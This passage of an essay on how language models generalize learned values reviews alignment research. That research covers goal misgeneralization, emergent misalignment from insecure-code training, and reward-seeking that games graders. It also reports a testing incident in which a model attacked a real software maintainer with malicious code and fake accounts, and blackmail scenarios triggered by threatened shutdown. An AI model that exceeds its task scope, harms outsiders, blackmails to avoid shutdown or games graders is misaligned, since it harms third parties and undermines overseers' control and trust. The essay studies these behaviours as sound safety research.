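Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may treat whatever the new request lacks as decisive, even if the policy does not require it. Or the strong cases may raise the standard that the models apply. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the models went beyond what Horty's rule justifies. Under that rule, a refund for a guest with no water does not require one for a guest with ten minutes of hot water, but it is not a reason to refuse one either.

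Accurate precedents could therefore make a good model worse. Without precedents, Sol agreed with the annotators' consensus in 94.9% of decisions. When the search supplied cases with the intended verdicts, its agreement fell by 15.4 points, and Opus's fell by 19.7. Opus agreed with the annotators 12.0 points more often when all the stored verdicts were reversed than when they were as intended. Checking the stored verdicts would not have prevented this harm, because the verdicts did not cause it.

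Most of these requests had no clear answer (the policy did not directly decide 35 of the 40 in the sample), so the annotators' consensus is an imperfect standard. The researchers wrote the requests and near-copies with help from an AI assistant, and chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek in particular. Even for DeepSeek, only 24 of the 65 stayed between 25% and 75% approval in further attempts, although the verdicts had a similar effect on the rest. Each decision was a single response to a short list of facts. A store of real requests would contain fewer near-copies and more irrelevant detail, and nobody has yet run this test on one.

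The results still matter for case repositories, which are supposed to make a model apply a community's verdicts to similar questions. Four of the seven models tended to follow recorded verdicts, right or wrong, while the other three mostly did not follow them. But all seven had a written policy that was supposed to override the precedents. They might give past verdicts more weight on questions that no written rule covers, where a repository would be most useful.

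## Do learned goals and values hold where there is no close precedent?

Hammond supplied CHEF's goals with each request, so the program did not have to determine what makes a good dinner. The record of case-based systems can help us predict how well solutions carry over to new problems, but it contains almost nothing about goals that a system has learned for itself, because people nearly always chose the goals.

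The distinction between matching precedents and applying rules still gives us two rival predictions about the aims that a language model learns in training.

Suppose a company trains a help-desk model on thousands of conversations in which the agent told customers the truth about their printers, then has the model negotiate with a supplier. If the model matches precedents, it may be less honest there, because no training conversation was much like a negotiation. Or its honesty may depend on surface resemblance, so that it tells the truth about printers but not about delivery dates. Removing the training conversations most similar to a situation should also make the model less honest in that situation.

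If the model has learned an abstraction, it will apply that abstraction in the negotiation too. But the conversations may not determine which one it learns. If the truthful answers were also the ones that pleased customers, the model might have learned to please whoever reads its messages. That aim would carry over to the negotiation just as well, where it might lead the model to accept the supplier's first price. Both predictions can hold for the same model, since it may learn some values narrowly and others broadly.

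### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the levels competently but often ran past the coin to the end.

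More training of the same kind does not solve this. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent practiced for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and still failed in the same way. The coin was on the right in every level, so the agent could not learn from the rewards to prefer the coin to the end of the level. The clinic's records had the same gap, with hundreds of cases of consent and none of refusal.

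The failure alone fits both predictions, because an agent would run to the right whether it copied what had worked in similar levels or had learned "go to the end" as a general rule. The effect of changing the training levels is more informative. The more often the 2021 researchers placed the coin randomly during training, the less often the agent ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to generalize to coins anywhere in the level.

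A precedent matcher should have done well on coins near that fifth and worse on coins farther left. This agent seems to have learned an abstraction, and a little variety in training was enough to make that abstraction the intended one. But a CoinRun agent learns everything from one game, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before it is trained on anything new.

### Insecure code and general bad behavior

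In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on a narrow task could change its behavior well outside that task. They fine-tuned (further trained) several models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general prompts. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

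Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code in an educational context, such as someone asking for a vulnerable program to use in a class.

If the models had been matching precedents, the bad behavior should have stayed close to programming, and the insecure code should have taught much the same lesson with or without the educational purpose. The two versions differed in what the answer implied about the assistant. An assistant that slips a flaw into someone's program is harming them, while one that supplies a flawed program for a class is doing what the teacher asked. The models apparently learned something about how the assistant treats people and applied it to unrelated questions. This fits the abstraction prediction, including the part about unintended lessons.

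*Re-Emergent Misalignment* adopts another interpretation in its subtitle, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment. On this view, the insecure code mostly weakened the good behavior that earlier training had produced, so it would be the models' good values that failed to hold. The two controls show that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the erosion, but they do not rule out this interpretation.

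A more direct test is to remove examples, as Hu and colleagues did with sums. If an unwanted trait depends on nearby examples, filtering out those examples should remove it. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini, trained to imitate example responses, that, unlike other models, expressed negative emotion, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

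Engels and Nanda traced the last two traits largely to the teacher model, which had written the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, the trait disappeared when a different teacher wrote the responses, but not when the prompts were dropped from training. Precedent matching does not seem to explain a trait that persists after its examples are removed. However, one of their hypotheses is that the filters missed very mild examples of the trait, which would mean some precedents remained. They do not know which features of the data transferred the traits.

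Researchers also find it hard to predict which other traits will change when they train one. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) trained models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies, then measured the effect on all 24. The researchers invited outsiders to predict the results before releasing them. On a scale where 0 means no information and 0.85 was the highest possible score, the best entry scored 0.36. It had left many predictions blank, and counting those as predictions of no change lowered its score to 0.28, which put an entry based on human psychology first with 0.30. The predictions were better than chance, but a developer could not rely on them to anticipate the side effects of further training.

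### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026, a model failed to act on a value it could state. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

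Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it targeted were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by recreating the situation with simulated tools in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They condensed the record of the run just before the attack into a summary, as agents routinely do during long tasks, and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some trials the model continued the task from this summary, while in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

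After about four additions of evidence that a real person would suffer, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its rate of attack did not fall, and it still attacked in every trial with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 trials.

Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

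Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They had no details of the training, so they could not test this explanation. It would fit the precedent-matching prediction, because a question about whether an act is harmful looks like an ordinary chat, and a long hacking task does not. However, a correct answer to such a question shows only that a model can recognize harm, not that it is disposed to avoid it.

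Under the abstraction prediction, the explanation is instead that Mythos 5 had learned to complete tasks and applied this aim where it should not have. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such files. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Some less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

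The two explanations are compatible. Concern for strangers may have depended on familiar settings, while the aim of finishing the task did not.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results.

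The low attack rates also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack more often when attacking is easier. The later Claude models more often gave scope or harm as their reason, but their outputs also more often raised the possibility of an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that recognizes a test has a close precedent for how to behave in it, so its good behavior there is weak evidence of how it would behave in situations it does not recognize.

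### Pleasing the grader

Completing the task and getting a high score are both aims that would be useful in nearly every kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model, called the grader, scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. For example, someone asked a version of an OpenAI model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

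That example comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to measure the tendency. A reward-seeking model is hard to tell from one that shares its developers' goals, because both behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught models that the grader wanted one thing and somebody else wanted the opposite.

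They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. The first copy learned that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used list comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader opposes them

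If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that followed the user instead would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. Comparing two opposite copies also removes the effect of having just read about list comprehensions, which may by itself make a model use them more often.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training progressed. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small.

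The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended strongly on whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty or task completion, while the early version's depended on this much less.

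To check the measure, the researchers tested it on models whose tendencies they knew. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat for reward, the gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which had developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

Reward-seeking fits the abstraction prediction. The late version applied one general aim to both coding style and honesty, and adjusted its behavior to new information about what the grader would reward. This aim is dangerous because a model that has it could pass every honesty test it treated as graded and still lie elsewhere.

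But the evidence comes from one company's training run, and other training may not have the same effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it. Suppose 40% of a model's responses include some thought about the grader. These responses score better on average, so a round of training makes them 1.2 times as likely. The share then rises from 40% to 48%. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the same result:

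change in share = Cov(w, z)

Here z is 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for one without it, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the response's probability. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much z and w vary together. In this example it is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4, or 0.08.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with a very simple program that chose from a fixed list of actions. The reward depended only on the quality of the action, but the researchers made one trait correlate with quality. The trait became more common during training, and less common when they reversed the correlation. If no action displayed the trait, training could not change it. So reward can select only among the behaviors that a model produces in training, and it does not directly affect how the model behaves in situations that never come up there.

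Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had earlier proposed the same hypothesis. In its toy model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough.

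For example, suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn reward if there are ten kinds, but only ten chances if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in either case.

In CoinRun, variety led the agent to the intended goal because moving the coin separated it from the end of the level, and the reward stayed with the coin. But varying the tasks does not separate what the developers intend from what the grader rewards, since every task has a grader. The two differ only when the grader makes a mistake, and on those tasks training favors the model that follows the grader. Doing what the user meant also works in many environments, so variety should favor that strategy too. The outcome probably depends on how often graders reward the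 wrong thing and which strategy the model tries first.

### Teaching by example and teaching the reasons

Developers can try to supply examples for as many situations as possible if a model's values depend on nearby examples, but teaching the reasons behind good behavior may work better if models can learn general values. Anthropic has compared the two approaches using *Agentic misalignment*, its set of fictional scenarios in which a model can reach its goal only by doing harm. In one scenario, an AI that learns it will be shut down can blackmail the person responsible.

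In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first asked why Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took the harmful option. They concluded that its safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats, while in the scenarios the model acted on its own with tools.

Two of their results fit the precedent-matching prediction. Sonnet 4 did more harm when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the ethical question was the same. The researchers also improved its behavior by adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chats used in safety training. The tools were of no use for the requests in those chats, and the harmful requests did not change, so the training seems to have carried over better once the chats looked more like the scenarios.

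Next, they trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented dilemmas much like the test scenarios. In one set, the assistant avoided the harmful option. In another, it also explained its ethical reasons. In a third, quite different set, a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the model's intended character and values. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions in three scenarios, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

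| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless choice with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the similar dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on the advice also did better on a broader test of misaligned behavior. Advising a person in a chat looks very different from acting alone with tools, but both can involve the temptation to break the rules to reach a reasonable goal. The result is some of the best evidence that a model can learn an intended value as an abstraction.

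This result is weaker evidence that principles work better than examples, because the advice also consisted of examples. Claude revised each answer to match the constitution as the last step in writing the advice. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, so training on a different kind of situation did little by itself. The revision may have improved the answers in several ways besides adding better reasons.

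Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in a blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the principles more directly, by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail and the constitution does not mention such scenarios. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

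Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence that they had adopted it and not just memorized it. Still, models, even Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Nobody has a procedure for applying a constitution that is as exact as the one Hu and colleagues' models recited for addition.

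The order of training may also matter. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* describes a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program in which models were trained on texts explaining their intended values before they were trained on examples of behavior. They then followed those values better, including in situations the training had not covered. Lin and colleagues' planning models likewise did best when they learned the abstract form of a problem before they were trained on it in English.

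The effects of rewarding good behavior can also carry over without any such texts. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, improved models' results on many other alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. After 100 training steps, the model did better in subject areas left out of training and on separate alignment tests, and it held up better when prompts pushed it to play a harmful character. But the same method had much weaker effects on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

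None of these methods has yet carried over to every new situation that researchers have tried. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic published case studies of frontier models in new simulated workplaces, including one where an agent altered records and another where an agent hid a code change. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has used its new methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had presumably received this training when it attacked the maintainer's project.

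The difference may be partly that the blackmail scenario is plainly an ethical dilemma, much like the ones in the advice data, whereas the hacking challenge looked like a technical problem. Nothing in the challenge prompted the models to think about who might get hurt. In Järviniemi and colleagues' recreation of the incident, models that attacked had considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Like Gick and Holyoak's subjects, the models mostly needed a hint, and could usually identify the harm once someone asked. But in some runs a model considered the harm without being asked and attacked anyway.
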